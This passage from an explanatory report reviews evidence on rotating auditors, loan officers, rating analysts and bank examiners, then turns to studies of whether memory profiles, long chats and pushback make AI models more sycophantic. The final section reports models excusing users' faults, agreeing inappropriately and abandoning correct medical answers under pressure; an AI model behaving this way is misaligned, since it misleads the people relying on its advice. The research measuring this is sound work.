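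Korea's rule is useful to study because companies there disclosed both audit fees and audit hours. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) compared companies that had to change audit firms with companies that had long-serving auditors before 2006, and with companies that changed by choice under the rule. Abnormal accruals, a measure of audit quality, did not differ significantly in either comparison.

Companies that had to change auditors paid significantly more than companies had paid before the rule, though less than those that kept their auditor during the same years. New auditors were evidently still discounting to win clients. Fees and audit hours also rose at companies that did not have to change, and Kwon and colleagues concluded that the rule had affected the whole market. That is possible, since every auditor now expected a successor and had a reason to work harder. But comparing the years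 before and after 2006 can't separate the rule's effect from anything else that changed in Korean auditing. If the extra hours were a response to the rule, they did not visibly improve accruals at the companies that rotated.

A doctoral thesis, *Mandatory Audit Rotation*, comes closest to separating the effect of the rule from the effect of changing auditors. It covers three countries that adopted rotation rules. After adoption, companies manipulated their profits less, were less likely to just meet an earnings target, and recognised losses sooner. But audit quality was lower in the year before and the year after a change of auditor.

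If both findings are right, the length of the term matters a great deal. As an invented example, suppose the rule improves every audit by 3 units, but the first and last years of each relationship are 6 units worse than the others. A ten-year term gains 30 units and loses 12, an average gain of 1.8 a year. A five-year term gains 15 and loses 12, an average gain of 0.6. At four years the gain disappears. Whatever the true numbers are, a shorter term means auditors change more often, so the weaker first and last years make up a larger share of all audits.

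The improvement after adoption is less certain than the dip around each change of auditor. Governments often tighten several rules together after a scandal, so comparing the periods before and after adoption mixes the effect of rotation with the effects of the other rules. Those other reforms are less likely to explain the dip, because they would not follow each company's own timetable for changing auditors.

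The weak final year conflicts with the Chinese result. One explanation is that a partner who hands over to a colleague still has a reputation to protect within the firm, whereas a firm about to lose a client has little left to gain from it. Florio reports the argument that auditors won't invest in getting to know a client they must soon give up. The weak final year also fits the GAO survey, in which most audit firms expected to move their best staff elsewhere as a term ended.

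Italy has the longest record, with a rule in force since 1975. The rule did not prevent the scandals at Cirio and Parmalat, two Italian food groups, in the early 2000s, but those cases don't show how many frauds it did prevent. The United States had no such rule when Enron collapsed. Cameran and colleagues (2014) studied Italian rotation using published fees and confidential data on hours from many audit firms. Gipper and colleagues list this study among those whose results fit learning, meaning that audits benefit as the auditor gets to know the client. So changing auditors seems to do audits some harm, even in a country used to rotation.

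The European Union's rule took effect in June 2016. In its 2010 consultation paper, the Commission had argued that partner rotation was not enough, partly because departing partners might take clients with them. It also hoped that more frequent tenders would let smaller audit firms compete with the four largest. Opponents replied that large companies would just move from one of the four to another. Florio found little research on which side was right.

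It is still early to judge the European rule. A firm that took on a client in June 2016 reaches the ten-year limit only in 2026, or later if the member state allows an extension. Florio's review covers studies published up to 2022, so none of them could follow a client through a full term that began under the rule. The EU also limits the tenure of both partners and firms, whereas most researchers have studied only one of these limits.

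### The balance of 128 studies

Florio classified 128 studies published from 2000 to 2022 by whether they found rotation helpful, harmful or neither. Until 2015, about as many studies found it helpful as harmful. Since then, slightly more have found it helpful, at least in Australasia, Europe and the Middle East.

A slight majority is weak evidence, because a tally gives a study of a few hundred companies the same weight as one of several thousand. In the Middle East, most researchers also used questionnaires, so part of the favourable shift there may reflect people's opinions of rotation rather than its effects. Most of the studies are about audit quality, and few examine whether rotation makes auditors more independent, which is the main reason regulators give for requiring it.

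In a review, Florio concluded that whether rotation appears to work depends on the kind of rotation studied, the research method and the national rules. Florio therefore advises regulators to test rotation in their own country before requiring it, and to find out why it works in some places and fails in others.

In *Auditor rotation and audit quality*, a meta-analysis of 43 studies, Chihi and Casta (2014) found that changing the partner within the same firm was associated with smaller discretionary accruals, and that audit quality was better where rotation was voluntary. The first result is more favourable to partner rotation than those of the large American and Australian studies, which appeared later. The second may be a selection effect, since companies that choose to change auditors may be more careful in other ways.

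### Making the handover safer

Most of the evidence suggests that any harm from rotation occurs around the time of the change, and that changing firms does more harm than changing partners. In the data of Gipper and colleagues, a new audit firm worked about 9% more hours in its first year than other firms with a new partner, and charged about 15% less for a given number of hours. PCAOB inspectors were also about 14 percentage points more likely to find a deficiency. That last figure is based on few audits, because only 2.3% of the yearly audits followed a change of firm and inspectors examined fewer than a tenth of the total. The American companies also chose to change firms, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that does so.

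Audit quality can fall when the audit team changes, even if the firm stays the same. Hollingsworth, Neal and Reid (2020) studied American companies whose audit moved to a different office of the same firm. Overall, audit quality fell and fees rose after the move. The fall in quality appeared when the audit firm had started the move, and the rise in fees appeared when the client had. Evidently, the people who do the audit hold much of what the firm knows about a client, and a file does not fully replace them.

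One remedy is to avoid replacing the lead partner and the reviewing partner in the same year. Gipper and colleagues found that replacing both at once was more disruptive than an ordinary rotation. But two new partners also seemed to take a fresher look. Their clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to announce a restatement in the first year than clients with only one new partner. An audit firm that staggers the changes keeps someone who remembers the client, but it may find fewer old errors.

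Shadowing works within a firm but is hard to arrange between rivals. The thesis on three countries suggests detailed handover files instead, and European law already requires the departing firm to share some of its reports. A file can save the new team months of work but may also pass on the old auditor's opinions. A list of the client's supplier contracts and past errors helps the new auditor ask questions, whereas a note that the managers' forecasts have always been reliable is a reason not to question them.

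The thesis also suggests applying the "four-eyes principle" to first-year audits, which means that a second auditor checks the work of the first. If each auditor has a 60% chance of finding a misstatement and they work independently, at least one of them will find it 84% of the time. But newcomers tend to miss the same things. Suppose a fifth of misstatements cannot be found by anyone who does not know the client, and each auditor finds 75% of the rest, which gives the same 60% overall. Then two auditors together find 75% of all misstatements, still 15 points more than one auditor alone. The second check need not take much time. At a typical client of the large American firms, the reviewing partner spends 51 hours on an audit of 6,530 hours, so a second reviewer who spent as long would add less than 1% to the total.

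The thesis suggests considering these measures but does not test them. Biswas and colleagues propose something similar for Australia, with quality controls aimed at audits that follow a change of firm. In 2020, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended a softer rule, which would have companies put their audit out to tender every ten years or explain publicly why they had not. A company could then keep a good auditor, but the auditor would still have to expect that a rival might soon read the file.

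## Rotating bank examiners, loan officers and credit rating analysts

The best evidence on how people behave when they expect a successor comes from bank lending. A lender's work is easier to judge than an auditor's because researchers can see which borrowers later fail to repay.

### A bank that moved its loan officers after three years

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a large multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Their data cover 1,248 borrowers and 100 loan officers, starting in December 1997. Each borrower had one officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the borrower's risk every month. Officers could assign ratings from 1 (the lowest risk of default) to 3 at their own discretion. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for borrowers that had already stopped paying.

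These two tasks conflict. An officer who downgrades a borrower also admits that the loans she recommended have turned out badly.

The bank's policy recommended that an officer keep a borrower for at most three years. For the first two and a half years, an officer's chance of losing a given borrower in any month was below 5%. But of the relationships that reached the 34th month, 58% ended within three months. After that the monthly chance fell by half. An officer could therefore anticipate the likely handover, and its date depended on when she had taken on the borrower, regardless of how the borrower was doing.

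Hertzberg and colleagues checked how well the ratings predicted default in the next twelve months. They also used other banks' ratings of the same borrower in the same month, from Argentina's public credit registry. Other banks should also have noticed if a borrower's finances got worse, so a change in this bank's ratings alone suggests that its loan officer was the cause. The table shows how much more likely a borrower rated 2 was to default than one rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings.

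| Point in the relationship | Extra chance of default for a borrower rated 2 |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 pp |
| End of the second year | 0 pp |
| End of the third year, with a handover likely | 28 pp |

After two years, an officer's choice between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 added nothing to what the other banks' ratings already showed. The officers' ratings had become systematically too favourable. In the third year the officers downgraded risky borrowers, and the bias disappeared.

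The officers probably knew about the problems all along. Each month they also entered a borrower's accounts, repayment record and collateral into a program, which produced a separate rating without using their judgement. That rating predicted default about equally well throughout the relationship, so the officers had evidently kept collecting information. In DeAngelo's terms, they remained about as likely to find a problem but became less likely to report it.

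Growing knowledge of the borrower can't explain the pattern either, since it should have made ratings steadily better. The officers were responding to the threat of a handover rather than to the arrival of a new officer, because ratings improved just as much in relationships that continued past the third year with the same officer.

### Why an officer reports bad news before leaving

Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model of an officer's reputation. The bank does not know whether an officer is skilled. A skilled officer is more likely to make loans that go well, and also more likely to notice when one goes badly. Reporting a bad loan therefore makes her seem worse at choosing loans but better at spotting problems.

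This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by assuming that a bad loan stays bad. The bank initially believes the officer has a 50% chance of being skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%.

Suppose an officer notices a bad loan and reports it. A skilled officer would be in this position with probability 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, and an unskilled one with probability 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The bank's estimate of the probability that she is skilled therefore falls from 50% to 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or 43%. If nobody else will look at the loan and the bank expects officers to keep quiet, staying quiet leaves the estimate at 50%, so she doesn't report it.

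Suppose a successor is about to take over. She did not make the loan, so she has no reason to hide the problem, and she has an even chance of noticing it. If she reports it, the bank's estimate of the first officer falls to 20%, and if she reports nothing, the estimate rises to 60%.

| What the first officer does | No successor | Successor expected |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the bad loan | 43% | 43% |
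| Keeps quiet | 50% | 40% on average |

When a successor is coming, an officer does better to report a bad loan. Once the bank expects officers to report what they find, getting caught hurts an officer even more. The estimate then drops to about 8%, because she seems to have made a bad loan and also failed to notice it.

But having a successor doesn't always make officers report honestly. If skilled officers noticed only 65% of bad loans and unskilled ones 35%, reporting would leave the estimate at 32%, and the first officer would do better to stay silent and risk being exposed by the successor.

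An officer also has a reason to wait until the handover is close, because the borrower may recover and then the bank never learns that the loan was in trouble. In the Argentine data, 37% of borrowers rated 2 defaulted within a year, so most did not.

The officers' careers fit the model. The researchers had no data on pay, so they tracked how many borrowers and how much lending the bank gave each officer to manage. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year of their relationship lost about 15% of the companies in her portfolio, while one who did so in the first six months lost none. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the previous officer's loss was two to four times as large as if she had reported it herself.

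New officers' ratings predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced, so the new officers apparently did not exaggerate bad news to look observant. Downgrades were also about ten times as common in the third year as just after a handover, so departing officers had left little bad news for their successors to find.

The effect did not appear among the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, perhaps because the bank already had a settled opinion of them. Ratings were more biased when the officer had lent the borrower a lot and so bore more responsibility.

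More honest ratings also changed the bank's lending, which responded more to ratings as the handover neared. Credit to companies with an average downgrade shrank by an estimated 5% to 9%. Yet the bank lent more in total, probably because it could tell good borrowers from bad ones.

This is strong evidence that expecting a successor can make a checker more honest, as Chinese audit partners seemed to be in their last year with a client. But it comes from one division of one bank, and half of the relationships lasted 18 months or less, well short of the limit. Hertzberg and colleagues could not say whether a two-year or five-year rule would have worked better, because they had no measure of the knowledge the bank lost at each handover.

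The three-year rule also worked only part of the time. Ratings were least useful in the second year, when replacement was still some way off. Officers already faced some chance of losing a borrower then, but that did not keep them honest. Many early handovers, however, followed a default, when the bank passed the company to a specialist, so they are a poor guide to the effects of random reassignment.

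### Credit rating analysts

A credit rating analyst does similar work to a loan officer, but the borrower usually pays for the rating and outside investors bear the losses. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied 1,263 listed American companies that the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated between 1986 and 2005. After 11 years with the agency, a company had a rating 0.61 notches higher than a similar company in its first year. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+.)

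Older companies may deserve better ratings, but S&P's long-standing clients did not default less often than comparable companies. This is weak evidence on its own, because defaults are rare and 0.61 notches is a small difference. Stronger evidence comes from investors, who demanded higher interest on bonds from long-standing clients than on equally rated bonds from newer ones. S&P also downgraded long-standing clients' bonds more often after they were sold. The benefit of a long relationship was largest for companies whose prospects were about to get worse, which had the most to hide.

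Mählmann could not tell whether companies had learned what to show the agency, much as an audit client may learn how to argue, or whether the agency favoured its best customers. The study measures how long a company has dealt with the agency, which corresponds to audit firm tenure. Replacing the analyst would not change who pays the fee, and the company would keep most of what it had learned.

Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, matched S&P, Moody's and Fitch ratings of 1,721 companies between 2000 and 2011 with the analysts named in the reports. They compared analysts from different agencies who rated the same company in the same quarter. If an analyst who has covered an airline for eight years rates it higher than another agency's analyst who has covered it for one, the airline's finances can't be the reason, because both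 are rating the same airline in the same quarter.

Lasting differences between individual analysts explained 27% to 30% of the variation in these credit ratings, about ten times as much as differences between the agencies did. Longer experience had opposite effects depending on where the analyst gained it.

| Analysts with more years of experience | Ratings compared with other analysts' | Accuracy |
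|---|---|---|
| Covering the same company | More optimistic | Lower |
| Working at the agency | Less optimistic | Higher |

Fracassi and colleagues measured accuracy with a method from Moody's that tests whether the companies that default had the lowest ratings. They also checked whether optimistic ratings came before a rise in the interest investors demanded, and found similar results.

These findings support both the capture view and the expertise view. Analysts seem to get better at rating companies as they gain general experience, but worse at rating a particular company the longer they cover it. Moving them between companies would keep their general experience while limiting how long they cover any one company. The main weakness of this evidence is that agencies choose which analysts cover which companies. An agency may leave a lenient analyst with a company that likes the ratings, in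 which case leniency would be causing long coverage rather than resulting from it.

If covering a company for years makes analysts too optimistic, a new analyst should tend to give lower ratings, but lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose an analyst rates ten companies A, and two later default. If a new analyst lowers all ten to BBB before then, investors still can't tell which two are in danger. Lowering only those two would make the ratings much more useful, although the average would fall by less. Lowering all ten could still be an improvement if an A rating is supposed to mean that default is very unlikely.

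New analysts also have a motive to be strict, because they aren't responsible for the old rating and they get the credit for spotting trouble. Only later defaults can show whether a new analyst's stricter ratings are better, as they did for the new loan officers in Argentina. In Fracassi and colleagues' data, accuracy fell as optimism rose, so part of any drop in ratings after a change of analyst could well be a correction.

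The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies requires rotation, limiting a lead analyst to four years with the same rated company, other analysts to five, and the people who approve ratings to seven. They must then stay away from that company for two years. Agencies have to replace people one at a time. For ordinary company ratings, the rule does not limit how long a company can stay with an agency, so it would do little about any favouritism that comes from fees. S&P and Moody's had begun to rotate analysts by 2008 after pressure from investors and regulators, according to Hertzberg and colleagues.

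### The rules for American bank examiners

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). An examiner-in-charge leads the team inspecting a bank, and he or she drafts the report and ratings.

At the FDIC, a case manager in a regional office then reviews the draft. The case manager can revise the proposed ratings after discussing the changes with the examiner-in-charge, if regional managers approve. For banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the case manager is also the main point of contact.

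| Role | Longest service at one bank |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, central point of contact for large and foreign banks | 5 years, as a general rule |
| OCC, examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years |
| FDIC, examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years, then at least 2 years away |
| FDIC, examiner-in-charge of a small bank | 2 examinations in a row |
| FDIC, case manager for a large bank | No limit |

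Two reports by GAO, the congressional investigators who studied auditor rotation in 2003, describe these rules. The first, *Bank Supervision* (2020), lists rotation among 11 ways the FDIC tries to prevent capture. The FDIC did not write its rule for small banks until 2019, to formalise what had largely been an informal practice.

GAO's main argument for rotation is that it limits how much any one employee can affect a bank's supervision, and so makes that employee less worth winning over. This argument doesn't depend on examiners becoming more deferential over time. If a bank spends two years winning over an examiner, it gains eight years of leniency if the examiner stays for ten, but only three if the examiner must leave after five.

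However, rotation would not stop an examiner from hoping for a job in banking. The FDIC had a policy of re-checking the work of any examiner-in-charge who went to work for a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. GAO found that the FDIC did not systematically ask departing examiners where they were going, so it could miss cases that needed re-checking.

GAO also read the files of eight small-bank examinations. In two, the report left out some of the risky areas that the team had planned to cover, although the file recorded that the team had followed the plan. None of GAO's four recommendations was about changing the rotation rules. The FDIC neither agreed nor disagreed with them, and GAO judged that the actions the FDIC promised would deal with two.

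### The dispute over FDIC case managers

After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, Congress asked GAO whether supervisors had acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. GAO interviewed 109 examiners from three supervisory agencies. Its report, *Bank Supervision* (2024), criticised the FDIC for letting case managers stay with the same large bank indefinitely, which could lead them to form close relationships with the bank's managers.

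Part of the evidence came from examiners at a few banks. Staff at two selected institutions described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the banks that may have been inappropriate. GAO interviewed the FDIC examiners of four institutions, and those at two said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them.

The FDIC rejected the recommendation on rotation. It replied that case managers are a separate safeguard against capture because they check the examiners' work, and that they work in regional offices and visit banks only for occasional meetings. It also said that GAO had ignored its other safeguards, and that the Federal Reserve and the OCC have no equivalent job for comparison. More broadly, it objected that some findings seemed to rest solely on interviews with individual examiners.

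GAO answered that its 2020 report had treated case managers as a check on examiners, but that the new evidence pointed to a risk of capture among the managers themselves. It had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because some feared retaliation, so it did not give the FDIC the details. But it narrowed the recommendation to the largest banks because it accepted that a rule for every case manager could be a burden, and it acknowledged that case managers need not work on site.

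The FDIC is right that a second person's review protects against a captured examiner. But that protection is weaker if the reviewer, who decides after the examiner, can be captured too. Working in a regional office, at some distance from a bank's executives, should limit a case manager's friendships with them, but the case manager could still become committed to ratings they have approved for years.

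GAO repeated its call in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the FDIC's chairman dated 8 June. GAO recommends only that the FDIC consider a rotation requirement, although the letter describes the benefits of adopting one. The letter includes no new reply from the FDIC, whose stated position is still its objection to the 2024 report.

Over the same period the FDIC did adopt another of GAO's recommendations, and it now requires managers to consult the examination team and others concerned before making substantial changes to findings at large banks. This gives examiners a chance to object, which may provide some of the benefit of rotation while keeping a case manager who knows the bank. Neither GAO nor the FDIC has published a test of whether it does.

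### Changing the agency and changing the person

Two lines of research on bank supervision are easy to mistake for evidence about tenure. The first concerns banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was set in advance, the banks' condition is unlikely to explain the difference.

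But this compares two agencies with different incentives, so it does not show what happens as one examiner stays longer. The same state examiner could inspect a bank at every other examination for twenty years, and the same federal examiner could do the others. GAO counts alternation as a safeguard because it brings more people into a bank's supervision, which is a separate benefit from limiting tenure.

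Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences between individual bank examiners. If some examiners are strict and others lenient throughout their careers, rotation moves the lenient ones to different banks without making them stricter.

Suppose a strict examiner misses 20% of serious problems and a lenient one misses 40%, and each examines one bank for ten years. On average they miss 30%. If they swap banks after five years, they still miss 30% on average, but neither bank has the lenient examiner for all ten years.

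Rotation can still help if problems last. Suppose each bank has a problem that continues for ten years, and an examiner who misses it once will keep missing it. Without a swap, the examiners find 70% of such problems on average. With a swap, a problem goes undetected only if both examiners miss it. If their blind spots are unrelated, that happens 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of the time, so they find 92%. This benefit comes from having two different people look, and it would be just as large if neither ever became more deferential.

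There is almost no direct evidence on whether examiners become more lenient the longer they supervise a bank. GAO relied on interviews, general principles of internal control and the other agencies' rules, and did not compare the decisions of new and long-serving case managers. Researchers rarely see examination files, which are confidential, and a five-year limit prevents them from observing longer relationships, as it does for audit partners.

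The FDIC could test this question itself, because its policy requires staff to record any change to an examiner's proposed ratings in a database. If case managers softened ratings more often in their eighth year with a bank than in their second, and later events showed that the examiners were right, the case for rotation would be much stronger. If they softened ratings equally often throughout, GAO's worry about long service would have little support.

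Losing experienced staff also has drawbacks. Independent Banker reported that the FDIC's inspector general found frequent turnover among examination staff in the agency's New York office before Signature Bank failed, and that the temporary replacements often lacked experience with large banks. Because this turnover was unplanned, it is not a fair test of a rotation rule, which gives an agency years to prepare a successor. Lost knowledge also doesn't fully explain Signature's failure. GAO found that supervisors had identified problems with the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, during the five years before it failed, but the bank had not fixed them in time.

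### Why auditing looks different

The studies of loan officers and rating analysts found clearer effects of time in a relationship than most studies of audit partners, partly because lending and rating judgments are easier to check. Loan officers rate borrowers every month, and researchers can compare those ratings with what the borrowers did within a year or so, and with other lenders' ratings of the same borrowers. Audit researchers mostly rely on noisy proxies such as accruals, so a decline in honesty as large as the one in Argentina might be hard to detect in auditing.

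The jobs also differ in ways that should affect how people behave.

| Checker | Who pays for the work | Who makes the judgement | Evidence on long service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit partner | The company being audited | A partner, with a team and a second partner who reviews the work | No clear decline within five years |
| Loan officer | The bank that bears the loss | One officer | Ratings less informative until a handover nears |
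| Rating analyst | Usually the borrower | A small team, then a committee vote | More optimistic and less accurate |
| FDIC examiner | All insured banks, through deposit insurance premiums | A team, then a case manager | Almost none |

The Argentine loan officers hid bad news even though they worked for the bank, which would lose money if their ratings were wrong, so payment by the client doesn't explain the pattern. Their bonuses grew with the revenue from their borrowers, which gave them some reason to keep lending, but the main pressure seems to have been concern for their own reputations. Audit partners and examiners may share that concern.

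The number of people involved probably matters more. One officer handled each borrower, so nobody else at the bank knew enough to contradict her. An audit partner works with a team that stays on when the partner leaves, and another partner reviews the opinion. If other people already know about a problem, one person's long service should do less harm, and replacing that person should reveal less.

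A successor's incentives also depend on who suffers when old mistakes come out. At the Argentine bank, exposing a bad loan helped the employer and did not hurt the new officer. A new audit partner who exposes a colleague's error may harm their own firm, and one who has shadowed that colleague is less likely to expose the error.

Bank examiners fall between these cases. They didn't make the loans they inspect, so a bad loan doesn't reflect on them as it does on a loan officer. But an examiner or case manager who has rated a bank sound for several years has a reputation tied to that rating. A successor who lowers it may embarrass the agency as well as a colleague, especially if the bank then fails.

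## Do long conversations and user profiles make an assistant more agreeable?

As a person keeps using an assistant, its context fills with text, it receives more facts about that person, and the person may repeatedly push back on its answers. Any of these could make the assistant more agreeable, but they can occur separately. If the teacher from the earlier examples spends an afternoon on algebra worksheets, she adds a lot of text but reveals almost nothing about herself. A short profile adds little text but reveals much more about her. If she asks about her plan to resign and then insists four times that the answer is wrong, she mostly adds pressure.

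### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closest to testing an ordinary relationship with an assistant. They asked 38 students at American colleges to take their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation with it for about two weeks. On average, a student asked 90 questions on 10 different days, and the conversation grew to 34,416 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 26,000 English words.)

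The researchers then gave these conversations to five models as context and asked each model for advice on ten personal conflicts. They took the conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who behaved badly, and chose only cases in which the readers blamed the person asking. They rewrote each case so that any student could have sent it, and ended it with a question such as whether the user had been wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if nothing in it suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

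Each model answered separately with no context, with a student's conversation, and with a short memory profile extracted from that conversation. It also answered after unrelated text of the same length, which the researchers assembled from existing chats about factual questions and writing tasks.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with unrelated text | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
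|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 pp | +12 pp | +45 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | none reported | +2 pp | +33 pp |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 pp | +4 pp | +16 pp |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 pp | +25 pp | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | none reported | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, the memory profile had by far the largest effect. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked the user's fault in roughly 75% of answers, up from 30%. The student's full conversation contained more information than the profile but raised the rate by only 12 points, so the amount a model could know about a student doesn't explain the result. A likelier reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the user's history.

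In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each guessed students' personalities from their conversations, and the students rated how accurate the guesses were. The models did not agree significantly more with students whose personalities they had guessed more accurately. This counts against the idea that an assistant flatters people more as it learns what pleases them.

The results for politics were different. The two models each described a policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation, and the students rated how closely each answer matched their own views on a four-point scale. Access to the conversation made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its answers moved a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views. The capture view predicts this, although the slant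 was not necessarily an error, because the models could choose any policy and one the student liked was a legitimate choice.

The estimates in the table are less precise than they look. The formula lets the effect of context vary with gender and politics, so each figure strictly describes only the eight of the 38 participants who were neither men nor liberal. The researchers found no significant differences between groups, so the figures probably hold roughly for the others. Llama 4 Scout's results need particular care because the model produced nonsense after 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated texts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

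### A matching profile and a long technical chat

Bhattacharjee and colleagues more cleanly separated the effect of preceding text from the effect of knowledge about the user. They gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each containing a doubtful claim by an invented user, and changed only the text before the message. The technical text in the table is a fixed 32,000-token series of maths, science and coding questions with answers.

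| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 pp |
| One-paragraph profile of somebody else | little change |
| Technical text | −1.45 pp |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 pp |
| Profile of the user, then technical text | +2.42 pp |
| Profile of the user, then the user's own conversation | +3.53 pp |

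Of the 14 models, Claude 4.6 Opus reacted least to the matching profile and GPT-4o Mini most. A stranger's profile had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the fit between the profile and the message. This comparison of relevant and irrelevant notes is the test needed for the capture view, and the result supports that view.

However, the researchers wrote each message to draw a model into agreeing with that particular user, so the matching profile was nearly always relevant. Most of a real profile is irrelevant to any one question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and do not claim it shows how often real assistants go wrong.

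The technical text slightly lowered the rate, so length alone did not make these models more agreeable. Yet three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested became more sycophantic after unrelated chats of about the same length. The results may differ because −1.45 is an average, and some of the 14 models may have moved the other way. Tone may also matter, because an assistant that has been helping with writing may sound warmer than one that has been solving equations. Neither team tested these explanations. For most models, though, unrelated text had a much smaller effect than a memory profile or a matching one.

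Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user. Another user's conversation can't help a model guess what the current user wants to hear, but it may set a friendly tone that the model continues.

The matching profile also mattered less when a lot of text followed it. It added 3.87 points after the technical text (from −1.45 to +2.42) but only 1.82 after the user's own conversation. The model may give less weight to text that is far back, or the conversation may already have contained what was in the profile. If real products behave the same way, someone who starts a new chat each day with the same profile at the top may get more agreement than someone who continues one very long chat.

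How open the user seemed to disagreement mattered more than any of this. The researchers labelled each message for that openness. With no added context, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with the least open users and 14.0% of the time with the most open. That 20-point gap is almost three times the average effect of a matching profile, and it appears in the first message.

### The same details in advice and in debate

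Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, asked whether the effect of personal details depends on the assistant's job. They had GPT-4o write 500 short self-descriptions from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education, employment and personality. Nine models then answered each question both with and without a random self-description attached. The models got no instructions on how to use the self-descriptions.

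GPT-4o Mini compared the two answers and picked the one that was, for example, more emotionally supportive. If the details made no difference, it would pick the personalised answer half the time.

| How often the personalised answer was... | Personal advice | Who was at fault in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| more emotionally supportive | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| more tentative | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| more accepting of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
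| more inclined to hold the user responsible | not tested | 50.3% |

When given personal details, the models were gentler in both kinds of conversation. When giving advice, they were also much more likely to question how the user saw the problem, and this increase was significant in eight of the nine models. This is the best evidence that an assistant can disagree better with someone it knows.

Suppose the teacher asks how to persuade her head to give her fewer classes. Without personal details, the assistant might list arguments she could use. If it has a description of her as a conscientious person who worries a lot, it might ask whether the problem is the number of classes or that she spends too long on each one. She may find that useful or patronising. The experiment shows that the models challenged users more, but it doesn't show that the challenges were right. The descriptions were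 random, so many can't have had much to do with the question.

The results for conflicts are hard to reconcile with those from the study of students. Both teams used cases from the same Reddit forum in which readers had blamed the user. Kelley and Riedl found that personal details did not change how much blame the models assigned, while Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made some models far less likely to mention any fault. The instructions could explain the difference, since only the memory profiles came with a request to personalise. Answer length may also have mattered. The models in the study of students had at most 75 words, which leaves little room for both sympathy and criticism, while the other models had about 250.

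Kelley and Riedl also tested debates in which a model argued for a position on one of 100 topics, such as whether biofuels are sustainable, and the user strongly agreed or disagreed. The judge rated the personalised reply as more open to the user 70.4% of the time. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal details make a model more independent as an adviser but less independent as a debating partner.

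The debate half of that conclusion is less well supported than the advice half. The judge measured openness by looking for hedging, questions and acknowledgements, which a model can add without changing its position. A reply that begins "I can see why you might feel that way" and then repeats the original argument could count as more open.

In the one model tested for this, Qwen3 235B, the effect came from personal content rather than extra text. When the user disagreed, a 136-word description of Washington, D.C. left the model's openness unchanged at 50%. A sentence or two giving only the user's age, gender, education, employment and income level raised it to 83.5%, nearly as high as with a full self-description.

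Personal details had little effect when questions had a known answer. The nine models answered multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy after a user insisted on a wrong option. Some models gave in, but they were not consistently more likely to do so when the user had included a self-description.

### What pushback does

In a longer experiment, one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position while another copy argued against it for ten rounds. Each extra round multiplied the odds that the defender had switched sides by about 1.65. For example, a 10% chance of having switched by one round would become about 15% by the next.

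Describing the opponent to the defender did not make the defender switch more often. If anything, it switched slightly less often. But it switched significantly more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, such as how the issue had affected the opponent's family.

Kelley and Riedl repeated the test with 250 invented users whose long-term goal conflicted with a short-term wish, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. Again, each round of pushback made the model more likely to support the wish over the goal, and personal stories increased the effect.

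Some of the switching in debates may have been reasonable, since the topics had no agreed answer and the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if the arguments were compelling. Each round also added both text and pressure, and there was no comparison with ten rounds of friendly conversation. Long technical text had little effect in the Meta study, so pressure is a likelier cause than length. But only one model was tested, so the result may not hold for others.

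*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to pressure in very short conversations. The researchers paired each of 500 medical questions that had verified answers with a false claim checked by a doctor. The user either included the false claim in the first question or used it to challenge the model after it had answered correctly. The researchers ran 1.2 million trials on five models with public weights, varying who the user claimed to be and what evidence the user offered.

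| Condition | Gave in when the claim came first | Gave in when the user challenged a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 2.53% | 6.99% |
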